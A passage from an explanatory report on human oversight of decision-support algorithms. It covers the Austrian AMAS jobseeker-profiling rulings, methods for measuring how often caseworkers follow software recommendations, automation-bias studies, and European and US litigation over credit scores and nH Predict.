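On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their chances and were responsible for the assessment. They were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the calculated value, presumably obliged when their own assessment differed. They were trained to look for things the software left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications. They received an explanation of each classification and could ask a designated colleague to check one that looked wrong.

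The court also relied on two technical safeguards. AMAS regularly recalculated each person's chances, but it could not overwrite a value that an adviser had corrected. AMS also tracked corrections so that it could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the results.

The authority had cited expert reports suggesting that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. The court found "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. It concluded that the advisers' involvement was substantive and not merely formal.

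These findings describe the procedure and name the other factors, but they don't establish how much those factors would count, which the Supreme Administrative Court had also asked for. Two advisers could both ask every client about debts and housing, yet one might change a fifth of the low classifications and the other none. PPC Land's account mentions no evidence about which would have been typical.

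The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still file an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). There is no public sign that it did. The authority's December 2025 newsletter (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) discusses its extraordinary appeal in a video surveillance case but does not mention AMAS, and its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (Datenschutzbehörde, 2026), does not list the judgment among the year's important court decisions. This is weak evidence, because neither publication is meant to list every pending case, so a lawyer who wants to cite the judgment as final should check with the court.

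### The missing pilot figures

The 2025 court could draw on more than predictions, because AMS had tried the system out. *AMS Algorithm on trial* (Allhutter, Fischer and Mager, 2020) notes that testing began at the end of 2018, so the tests had well over a year to produce data before the ban.

AMS could probably have calculated an override rate from the later part of the pilot. Its December 2019 guidance uses separate names for the chances that the computer calculates and the chances that the adviser sets. If the system stored both, AMS could have counted how often they differed. The monitoring described in the 2025 judgment would have required the same comparison.

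AMS does not seem to have published such a count. In its August 2019 letter, it wrote that combining the software with the adviser's checks and corrections certainly gave the best results, but it gave no correction rate and no comparison with advisers working alone. The accounts of the 2025 judgment by PPC Land and Eurofound contain no override figures either, and they leave open whether the court saw any. Readers can look for such figures in the judgment's findings of fact. The Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2025) lists the judgment under case number W256 2235360-1 and links to the official text.

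Reports conflict on what happened to the pilot. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, as saying that the ban forced AMS to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020. PPC Land writes that the voluntary pilot continued until the courts had clarified the law, but also that AMS had kept the system suspended since January 2021. Kopf's account deserves more weight because it comes from the organisation that held the data. If he is right, the individual records were deleted before the first court ruled, although a summary in an internal report could have survived.

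A correction rate from the pilot might also have been a poor predictor of the rate under compulsory use. In April 2019, AMS told the ombud that it had so far only analysed and categorised people, and had not treated anyone differently because of the model. Advisers have little reason to correct a classification that doesn't affect the client. If they corrected 1% of classifications in the pilot, they might still have corrected 15% once a client's training depended on the result. The pilot was also voluntary, and advisers who choose to try new software may trust it more than their colleagues do, or be more interested in finding its mistakes.

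### Instructions as evidence of behaviour

AMS had no adherence rate to cite, so it relied on its instructions to advisers. Its December 2019 guidance suggests answers to clients' questions. If a client asks whether the classification can change, the adviser is to explain that the adviser's assessment always counts for more than the computer's. AMS issued this guidance three months before the authority sent its first questions, so the guidance is more credible than a document written for the court case. But AMS already faced public criticism of the software by then and had a reason to stress the adviser's role.

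The same guidance also helps the authority's case. If a client asks why the adviser rates her chances as he does, the suggested answer is that the rating comes from a probability calculation and is not his personal assessment. The guidance also describes the adviser's own classification as an additional step he can take if he has doubts, which suggests that the calculated group stands if he does nothing.

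AMS's documents also differ on when advisers would use the score. The 2019 letters and guidance call it a "second opinion", which implies that the adviser already has a first one. The description of the system in the Supreme Administrative Court's judgment calls it a starting point for the conversation. The 2025 finding that an interview always came before the assessment does not resolve this, because an adviser could look at the score before the interview, and it may then shape his questions.

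Even perfectly consistent instructions would have been compatible with very different adherence rates. Suppose AMAS puts 1,000 people in the low group and advisers interview all of them. With the same guidelines, training slides and software settings, the advisers might move 150 people to the medium group or only 5. Adherence to the low classification would be 85% in the first case and 99.5% in the second.

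Instructions can still provide strong evidence against an organisation. If AMS had blocked corrections, adherence would have been 100% by design, and no further evidence would have been needed. Permission to correct the score only makes lower adherence possible. Its likelihood depends on the burden a correction places on the adviser, and here the design gives AMS some support. Poland's system discouraged corrections, whereas Austrian advisers had a duty to depart from scores they disagreed with, and AMS was watching for advisers who never did.

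That monitoring is potentially the best of AMS's safeguards because it tracks what advisers do. To use it, AMS would need to know how many corrections to expect. If a careful adviser would correct 10% of classifications, a manager should act when someone corrects none in 200. If a careful adviser would correct only 1%, they would still have a 13% chance of correcting none in 200, so the manager would learn very little from that result. A court assessing such a plan can ask what number would trigger an intervention and who would carry it out.

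### Predictions of automation bias

The authority's expert reports concerned *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Research can show that this tendency exists without showing how strong it would be among AMS's advisers. The general prediction that people tend to follow algorithms fits Poland's clerks, who rarely changed a profile, but not the American judges who rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

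If the authority had to choose one precedent, it should have chosen Poland's similar profiling tool, which is the closest comparison. But Austria's rules on corrections were more favourable, and the Polish correction rate has no measured baseline. The Polish case is a good reason to demand data from Austria, but it can't replace that data.

The authority could have made its prediction more specific by showing how much time advisers had, how many clients each saw, and whether they had information that would reveal a wrong classification. It could also have asked advisers from the pilot to assess a few files containing obvious errors. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm* reports that researchers who studied AMAS for Austria's Chamber of Labour recommended teaching advisers new skills. That recommendation points to a plausible weakness, but it does not measure how advisers would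 behave.

### Who loses when the evidence runs out

When neither side can show how advisers will behave, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a court relies on a fact only if it is at least 80% sure of it. After hearing all the evidence, it thinks there is a 60% chance that advisers will mostly reach their own view and a 40% chance that the score will be decisive. On the same evidence, AMS loses if it has to prove that the score won't be decisive, but wins if the authority has to prove that it will be.

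The burden of proof usually matters less once a system has been running for a year. A court might be 90% sure that advisers were making the decisions if a log showed that they had moved 20% of people out of the low group, for reasons they recorded at the time, and equally sure that they weren't if it showed that they had moved almost nobody. Before launch there is no such log, so courts are much more likely to remain uncertain.

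The GDPR gives the authority an argument for placing the burden on AMS. Under its accountability principle, an organisation must be able to show that it processes personal data lawfully. The CJEU repeated this in SCHUFA, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof quotes the passage but doesn't say whether AMS must also prove that its score is not decisive, or who loses if that remains unclear. Austrian administrative courts investigate the facts themselves, which can reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it when the relevant events haven't happened yet.

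There are practical reasons to put the burden of proof on the organisation. AMS designed the system, ran the pilot and held the records, so it could produce evidence much more easily than anyone else. If missing data helped the organisation that could have collected it, organisations would benefit from not counting overrides. However, nobody can strictly prove how thousands of future consultations will go, and a regulator that demanded such proof would block good systems along with bad ones.

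The authority and the court both reasoned from missing evidence but reached opposite conclusions. The authority banned the system in 2020 because it could not rule out that advisers would rely on the score alone. The court annulled the ban in 2025 because it found no indications that they would treat the score as decisive. According to PPC Land, the court in effect accepted AMS's design as enough to make its case, then expected the authority to give a more specific reason for doubting it than general research on automation bias.

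That is a reasonable way to decide whether a system may start, provided someone then checks what happens, but it is a poor basis for claiming that advisers actually made the decisions. If AMAS had gone into service and the log had shown advisers following 99% of low classifications, the test in paragraph 79 would still have applied, and AMS could not have used its training slides to rebut that figure.

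Courts sometimes assume that evidence a party failed to keep would have harmed its case, but it would also be unfair to apply that assumption to AMS without qualification. If Kopf is right that the ban forced AMS to delete its data, AMS had a good excuse for having no records in 2025. It would have less of an excuse for leaving correction rates out of its August 2020 answer to the authority, because the pilot data still existed then. It is therefore worth finding out whether that answer included any.

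The ban was due to take effect on the day compulsory use would have begun, so it also prevented the one record that would have tested the authority's prediction, though it was not the only cause. After the first court annulled the ban in December 2020, the German news page *Automated Decisionmaking* reported that nationwide use could start in the spring. AMS did not go ahead, and *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* (Allhutter and Mager, 2021) described the launch as waiting for the Supreme Administrative Court. According to Kopf, AMS also had little left to launch.

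Letting AMAS start would have produced evidence, but at jobseekers' risk. By AMS's figures, up to 1,500 of every 10,000 people in the low group would have found enough work to reach the two-year target despite their scores. Some of them could have lost a training place if advisers had accepted the scores routinely. A limited trial with recorded overrides might have reduced that risk. VOL.AT reports that AMS will not revive AMAS, because too much time has passed and it would now probably use AI instead of the old regression model. It will therefore remain unknown how often advisers would have corrected the scores under compulsory use.

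## Estimating adherence before launch

A trial lasting a few weeks could have given AMS and Austria's data protection authority figures for the people, files and screens in dispute, in place of general predictions about automation bias. It would not have shown exactly what advisers would do under compulsory use.

### A trial for the benefits office

Suppose a regulator wants to know, before the benefits office launches its software, whether caseworkers would routinely follow recommended refusals. The office picks caseworkers at random from those who would use the software and asks them to decide a set of closed applications again. A random half see the software's recommendations. For the other half, the software stores its recommendations without showing them, which Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm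 Exposure*. The trial therefore measures adherence in the first group and baseline agreement in the second.

Old files have the gaps and contradictions of real work, but the office has to remove the original decision and keep each file away from anyone who handled it before. Invented files have a right answer that their writers chose. Language models have made them easy to produce, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* notes after testing radiologists on such cases. That study also shows a drawback of invented files, because its participants read descriptions of breast scans instead of looking at scans.

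Some of the recommendations should be wrong on purpose. For a few applicants who clearly qualify, the screen should recommend refusal, while the file contains a payslip showing that the recommendation is wrong. The fault at the Allegheny County hotline tested staff this way by accident, but an office that plants errors can choose which mistakes to test. The group without recommendations should get the same files, since some caseworkers will miss the payslip even without a wrong recommendation. The office should plant errors only in files that no longer affect anyone, and should leave those cases out of the main adherence rate, which they would distort.

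The errors should also be rare, because seeing many may make people suspicious, though people who see none at first may relax. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The review warns against applying these numbers directly to practice, since no real system produced the suggestions.

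Some decisions have no right answer, so a test can't plant an error in the algorithm's advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) instead uses a field experiment on college admissions that varies which of two equally defensible algorithmic assessments a reviewer sees for the same application. If decisions follow whichever assessment is shown, the algorithm is influencing them.

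Caseworkers in the trial should use the screen, override form and time allowance that the office plans for real work. Before anyone opens a file, the office should also fix its counting rules and decide what result would count against the software. For example, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the public registration of a trial on doctors, set out how answers would be scored about a month before the planned start. It also listed a planned 25 doctors per group and eight percentage points as the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect.

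### How many caseworkers the trial needs

Suppose the office expects caseworkers to refuse 70% of the applicants in question without the software, and wants to detect a rise to 80% with it. Such a rise would mean that the recommendation changed a third of would-be disagreements. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions in each group is

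7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The terms in brackets measure how much individual decisions vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected.

The office has to multiply this by the design effect, which is 3.9 if each caseworker decides 30 recommended refusals and the correlation between one caseworker's decisions (ρ) is 0.1. It then needs about 1,130 decisions in each group, which takes 38 caseworkers per group, or 76 in total. To disguise the trial's purpose, it can mix the 30 recommended refusals with 27 recommended grants and three planted errors. Each caseworker then decides 60 files, which takes 30 hours at half an hour per file.

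A measured rise of ten points would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. With the baseline held at 70%, the recommendation would have changed between 10% and 57% of would-be disagreements. This imprecise estimate would still be enough to show the regulator that the software was not practically binding under trial conditions.

The 38 people who see recommendations also each decide three cases with planted errors, making 114 decisions in all. If they follow 40% of the wrong recommendations to refuse, the 95% interval is roughly 30% to 50%, after adjusting for repeated decisions by the same person. If the other group, deciding without recommendations, refuses the same applicants 10% of the time, the wrong recommendations changed about a third of the decisions that would otherwise have been right.

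### Selective adherence in the Netherlands

An average adherence rate can hide differences in how readily people follow advice about different groups. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers. Each participant received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and the researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

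In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants more readily followed a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, with no significant difference between the two.

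The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal, so the result may instead reflect differences between officials and the people in the earlier samples.

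The null results on automation bias show only that an algorithm's advice had no detectably greater influence than the same advice from a person. Both could have had a large influence, and measuring it requires a group that gets no advice. The benefits office could test for selective adherence in its own trial by putting different names on otherwise identical files and comparing how often caseworkers follow an adverse recommendation for each name.

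### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, did include a group that received no advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose between two applicants 12 times.

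The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and, in a second task, received money that was tripled and decided how much to send back. The human resources staff earned more if the person they "hired" had done more sums correctly, and the bankers earned more if their "borrower" had sent back more. The researchers trained AI models on these results to grade applicants. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while a "fair" version left out both. Each professional worked with one version or no AI, and the researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

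Participants followed the fair and the generic AI at the same low rate. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either version.

Yet the advice changed who got chosen. Without an AI, participants favoured women over men with similar characteristics. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. Many small changes in the same direction were enough to reverse the result for women, even though an auditor who saw only the 55% might conclude that professionals had ignored the tool. A trial of software that might discriminate should therefore compare outcomes by group, with and without the recommendation, however low the adherence rate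 is.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their evidence for selective adherence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much without an AI as with one. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for the Commission, infers that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

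### Doctors given wrong advice

In trials with language models, researchers have planted errors more directly. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning.

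Doctors who saw the traffic-light warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups got wrong advice, so the difference measures only the effect of the warning. An earlier trial by the same team measured the effect of the errors by planting them in the advice given to one of two groups. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors in that trial could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The group with flawed advice scored significantly lower, even though every doctor had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

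A score for reasoning can't be converted into an adherence rate, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports adherence directly. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and left GPT-4's own mistakes in place. When GPT-4 offered a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time, compared with 30% when it included step-by-step reasoning. When it offered a ranked list of five possibilities with a wrong one at the top, they chose the top one 63% to 80% of the time.

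GPT-4 was wrong in five cases with the brief answer, four with the reasoning and seven with the list, so some of the gap between formats may come from differences in the cases. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without advice. Still, the rates differed greatly between formats even though the model and the profession were the same, so an office should test the screen it plans to launch.

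### Why rates may change after the trial

People in a trial know that someone is watching. A caseworker who normally approves refusals without opening the file may open every file during the trial, which would make adherence look lower than it will be after launch. Or she may follow the software more than usual because she thinks her managers want the trial to succeed.

Low stakes can also raise or lower the rate. Nobody loses a payment if a reviewer refuses a closed application, so she may take less care over it. She also won't have to explain a wrongful payment to her manager, so she has less reason to fear blame for rejecting the software's advice. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned only a few euros, and those who later discussed its realism had doubts about how it described applicants and presented the AI's advice.

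Trust also changes with experience. Suppose caseworkers would refuse 70 of 100 applicants without the software, 80 when they first see its recommendations, and 92 after a year of using it. A short trial would find an effect of 10 points, but the eventual effect is 22. Wang and Baiocchi call the first 10 the *immediate* effect and the other 12 the *habituation* effect, although they define both by outcomes such as patients' health instead of by decisions. They also define a *skilling* effect, the change in unaided performance after someone has used the algorithm and lost access to it. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes of this kind.

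Adherence can also fall over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research in Virginia, where judges used risk scores less as the years went by. To measure such changes, Wang and Baiocchi propose switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others, each at a randomly chosen date. Other people have it throughout or not at all. An office can then compare new users with experienced ones in the same month, when both face the same rules and kinds of applicant.

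Workloads tend to grow after launch, especially if the office bought the software to save time. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit per case, but few benefits offices could do the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, and *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the GPT-4o trial, adds fatigue and financial incentives to work fast. An office can test the effect of time pressure before launch by randomly giving some caseworkers 30 minutes per file and others 15. If halving the time raises adherence to planted errors from 40% to 65%, the regulator can estimate how a doubled caseload might affect adherence.

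### Pilots and borrowed rates

A limited pilot avoids several of these problems because caseworkers face real applicants, managers and backlogs. The office might use the software in four of its 20 branches for six months, which gives the novelty time to wear off. It could choose the branches at random instead of asking for volunteers, and hide the recommendation in a random share of cases.

The applicants bear the risk, however. The office can't plant errors in live cases, so it learns about missed mistakes only by checking decisions afterwards. It can reduce the harm by having a second caseworker, who has not seen the recommendation, read every refused application before the refusal takes effect. The log should keep the first caseworker's decision, since that is what the pilot measures. But a caseworker who knows that a colleague will check her refusals may take less care over them, which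 would change the behaviour the pilot is meant to measure.

A trial on closed files should come first, because it can reveal serious problems without hurting anyone. If caseworkers follow most planted errors even with enough time and someone watching, there is little reason to proceed to live cases. A good result justifies a pilot to test whether the rate holds in ordinary work.

Borrowing a rate from a similar system takes almost no effort, but published rates vary too much to predict the rate for a new system. In one laboratory study cited in *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. By contrast, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that police have followed incorrect advice even when they were not obliged to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*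 (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

An office can responsibly borrow a published rate only if its own denominator, share of adverse recommendations, override steps and time per case match those behind the rate. Few published rates are reported in enough detail to check this. They are more useful for planning, such as choosing the baseline and ρ in the sample-size calculation.

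### Approval with a trigger for investigation

Caseworkers may behave differently after launch than in a trial or pilot, so a regulator can approve the software on condition that the office keeps measuring how often they override it. Suppose caseworkers override 20% of recommended refusals in the trial. The regulator would then expect about 60 overrides in a month with 300 recommended refusals, and could require an investigation if there were fewer than 30, half the expected number.

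The regulator should check how often such a trigger would go off by mistake. If the office has ten caseworkers whose decisions resemble each other as much as those in the trial, and the true override rate is still 20%, the chance of fewer than 30 overrides in a month is between 1% and 2%. If the true rate has dropped to 5%, the trigger will go off in about 97% of months. If it has dropped to 10%, the trigger will go off in only about half of months, so a regulator who wants to catch a drop of that size has to set the trigger above 30 and accept more false alarms.

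The condition should specify who investigates, how soon, and what happens in the meantime. For example, an auditor from outside the benefits department might have 30 days to investigate, during which a second caseworker reads the file for every recommended refusal without seeing the recommendation. Workload should have its own trigger, because it can change before the override rate does. If the trial allowed 30 minutes per file, the regulator might require a review once the average falls below 20 minutes.

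Overrides may fall because caseworkers have stopped thinking, because the developers have corrected errors that caseworkers used to catch, or because a change in the law has made more cases clear-cut. To separate the first cause from the other two, the office can keep hiding the recommendation in a random 5% of cases. That gives about 15 recommended refusals a month, too few to judge a single month, but about 180 over a year. If baseline agreement has risen along with adherence, there is less reason for concern.

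### Why an override quota spoils the measure

An override quota is a poor substitute for an investigation. Suppose a regulator requires caseworkers to override at least 10% of recommended refusals. The software is right in 90 of every 100, and caseworkers who have almost stopped reading the files override two. To meet the quota, they reverse eight more at random. About seven of those eight recommendations will have been correct, so the office pays about seven people who don't qualify and still refuses most of those who do.

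In another office, caseworkers read every file and find four recommendations that they think are wrong. They also have to reverse some correct ones to meet the quota of ten. Both offices now report an override rate of 10%, so the regulator can no longer tell them apart. Without the quota, the rates would have been 2% and 4%, a small difference but enough to give an investigator a reason to look further.

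Managers can come to treat the trigger as a quota if they are penalized whenever the number of overrides falls below it. A manager who would lose a bonus at 29 overrides, for example, will make sure there are 31. Monthly totals that are repeatedly just above the trigger are a sign of this. The office should therefore use the trigger to start an inquiry and keep it out of performance targets.

Planted errors are harder to game. Once a month, the office could add 40 altered copies of closed files to the ordinary queue, each recommending refusal for someone who clearly qualifies, with payments and letters switched off. If caseworkers still catch 60% of these errors, as in the trial, they will override about 24 of the 40, while caseworkers who reverse one refusal in ten at random will override about four.

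## Proving adherence when the other side holds the records

An organisation can find out how often its staff follow the software by counting overrides, hiding recommendations and planting errors. A person it has refused can do none of this. She has a refusal letter and perhaps a line on a website saying that the organisation uses an algorithm. The organisation holds the log that would show whether the algorithm decided her case, and she may have to show that it did before she can see the log.

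European data protection law creates this circular problem in credit cases. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about her. Austrian and German appeal courts have allowed that demand only where an automated decision exists. Under SCHUFA, a credit agency's score is an automated decision only if it plays a determining role in what a lender or shop does. The claimant must therefore show what the lender or shop did with the score before the agency has to explain the score.

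### The Austrian credit-score judgment of June 2026

In April 2021 a man asked an Austrian credit agency what data it held on him. He complained to the data protection authority, which found in January 2022 that the agency had wrongly withheld information about automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in November 2025. On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, annulled that ruling.

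The lower court had found that a mail-order company looked up the man's credit rating in the agency's database on 14 April 2019. Such a check can help a company decide whether to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. The company's group also had its own credit agency, and the company could calculate an internal score. A negative report from either agency, or a low internal score, could lead to automatic refusal of the payment method. The court made no finding on whether the company had refused this man anything.

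The lower court thought it was enough that the score mattered to how the company dealt with its customers. The agency objected that a claimant should have to point to a concrete decision, not to the chance that the agency had "somehow, somewhere, sometime" contributed to one.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted the objection in paragraphs 11 to 16. It began with the SCHUFA test and held that the right to an explanation presupposes an automated decision (paragraph 12). A possibility that the score affected someone isn't enough, as the court had already held in December 2025 (paragraph 13). The lower court had made no findings about a concrete decision or its effects on the man (paragraph 15). Without those findings, nobody could assess whether the score had decisively influenced the company, or whether the company's decision had affected him seriously enough. A general statement that the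 score was a decisive factor could not replace them (paragraph 16).

The claimant therefore needs findings that the company made a decision about him and that the score played a part in it. An adherence rate helps prove only the second. Even if the company had refused 98% of customers with negative reports, that figure would not help a customer it had allowed to pay by invoice.

A customer who can prove that a shop refused him may also need to know what the agency reported about him before he can use the shop's adherence rate. Suppose 5% of a shop's customers have a negative report from the agency. The shop refuses invoice payment to 98% of them, and to 4% of everyone else for other reasons. Of 10,000 customers, it refuses 490 with a negative report and 380 without one. A refused customer who doesn't know what his report said can show only a 56% chance that it was negative. If he learns that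 it was, he can use the 98% rate as evidence that the shop followed the report, although the shop can still argue that its internal score would have led to the same refusal.

The man could still win his case, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found only that the lower court had failed to establish whether the score played a part. The lower court can now ask the mail-order company what it decided in 2019 and why, but the company may no longer know, since the judgment came more than seven years after the query.

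The rule has a sound reason, since without it an agency would owe everyone in its database an explanation of scores that may never have harmed them. But it requires the claimant to prove what part the score played in the refusal, which is the hardest thing to prove and which he knows least about. It would be fairer if he had to prove only the refusal, which he can usually do, and the court obtained evidence of the score's role from the shop and the agency, as an Austrian administrative court can.

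### What the Dun & Bradstreet ruling adds

The claimant in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), known as CK, started from a stronger position. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month and gave an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet as the reason. The operator had therefore disclosed both its decision and the score's role in it, and the dispute was about how much Dun & Bradstreet had to explain.

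The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the agency invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides what the claimant may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera (closed-door) procedure.

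The word "actually" matters because Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In its reference to the Court of Justice, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) thought it highly likely that the agency's information was false. The expert it appointed wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to each of her data points, and the ranges within which that value would have stayed the same. So that she could check the answer, he also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

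False information could explain the contradiction. The operator may also have applied an unusually strict cut-off, or refused CK for a reason of its own and blamed the score. A full account of how the agency calculated the score would expose false information, but not the other two explanations. To test those, CK would need the operator's cut-off and its decisions on other customers with similar scores. The ruling therefore lets claimants check the recommendation, but not find out how often operators follow such recommendations.

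Litigation has already made agencies disclose more. PPC Land reports an Austrian judgment of 28 May 2025 against a credit agency that had denied making automated decisions and said it had no specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that the agency had sent scores about him to other companies in 2016 and 2018, so a first denial isn't conclusive. But those scores indicated very good credit, so under the June 2026 judgment he would also have to identify a decision that one of them had determined.

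### The Munich order on SCHUFA scores

German civil courts put the burden on the claimant more bluntly. In OLG München (2025), a man sought to stop SCHUFA from scoring him automatically and to obtain damages and further information. On 21 July 2025, the Munich appeal court issued an order stating that it intended to reject his appeal.

The man had referred in general terms to credit card applications and car finance. The court wanted him to name a particular contract and prove that he had been refused it mainly because of a negative report from SCHUFA. One of his exhibits concerned another person. Another showed that a bank had refused him, but it weakened his case because the bank's reason was that there was no report. He had asked SCHUFA to stop issuing automated reports on him, and SCHUFA had complied while the case was running.

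The court held that SCHUFA owed the man no further explanation of its logic because he had not proved an automated decision. It added that SCHUFA's original letter had explained enough in any case. The man withdrew his appeal on 9 September 2025, so the order remained a unanimous but provisional view.

The Munich judges also said that SCHUFA did not settle the case before them. In SCHUFA, the EU court had to accept that a bank had refused credit because of the score, because the Wiesbaden court had presented the case that way. The regional court in Augsburg, which heard the Munich claimant's case first, could not make such a finding.

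Other German courts have disagreed with each other. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) also holds that a possible or abstract influence is insufficient. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Leipzig had held in May 2024 that an abstract risk was enough, and SCHUFA planned to appeal. The EU court may yet clarify the point, since Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, report that another case on automated credit scoring has been referred to it.

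Until then, a claimant in either country should get a dated refusal, ask the lender in writing for its reason, and request her score as of the refusal date, all before she asks the agency to stop scoring her.

### The suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

American civil procedure gives plaintiffs earlier access to the other side's records, because they can usually demand documents once their allegations are plausible, before proving them. The suit over nH Predict is an example. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public scheme for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, for instance in a nursing facility. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need that care by comparing her with similar past patients.

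Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying, and made employees follow the tool's "rigid criteria" under threat of dismissal. Healthcare Finance News reports that the suit cites an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which reported that the company set employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) attributes this target to naviHealth's internal documents and dates it to 2023. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, and no court has yet made a finding about the target.

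If the 1% target existed, its effect would depend on whether it applied to each patient or to an average. A per-patient target would allow a 20-day stay to differ from the prediction by less than five hours, which would leave staff almost no discretion. If the target applied to an average, one patient could stay ten days longer than predicted as long as another left ten days early. Both versions would put pressure on staff, but only the first implies that nearly every stay matched the prediction.

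UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything about coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company states that only these doctors issue denials, after an individual review and without relying on the tool.

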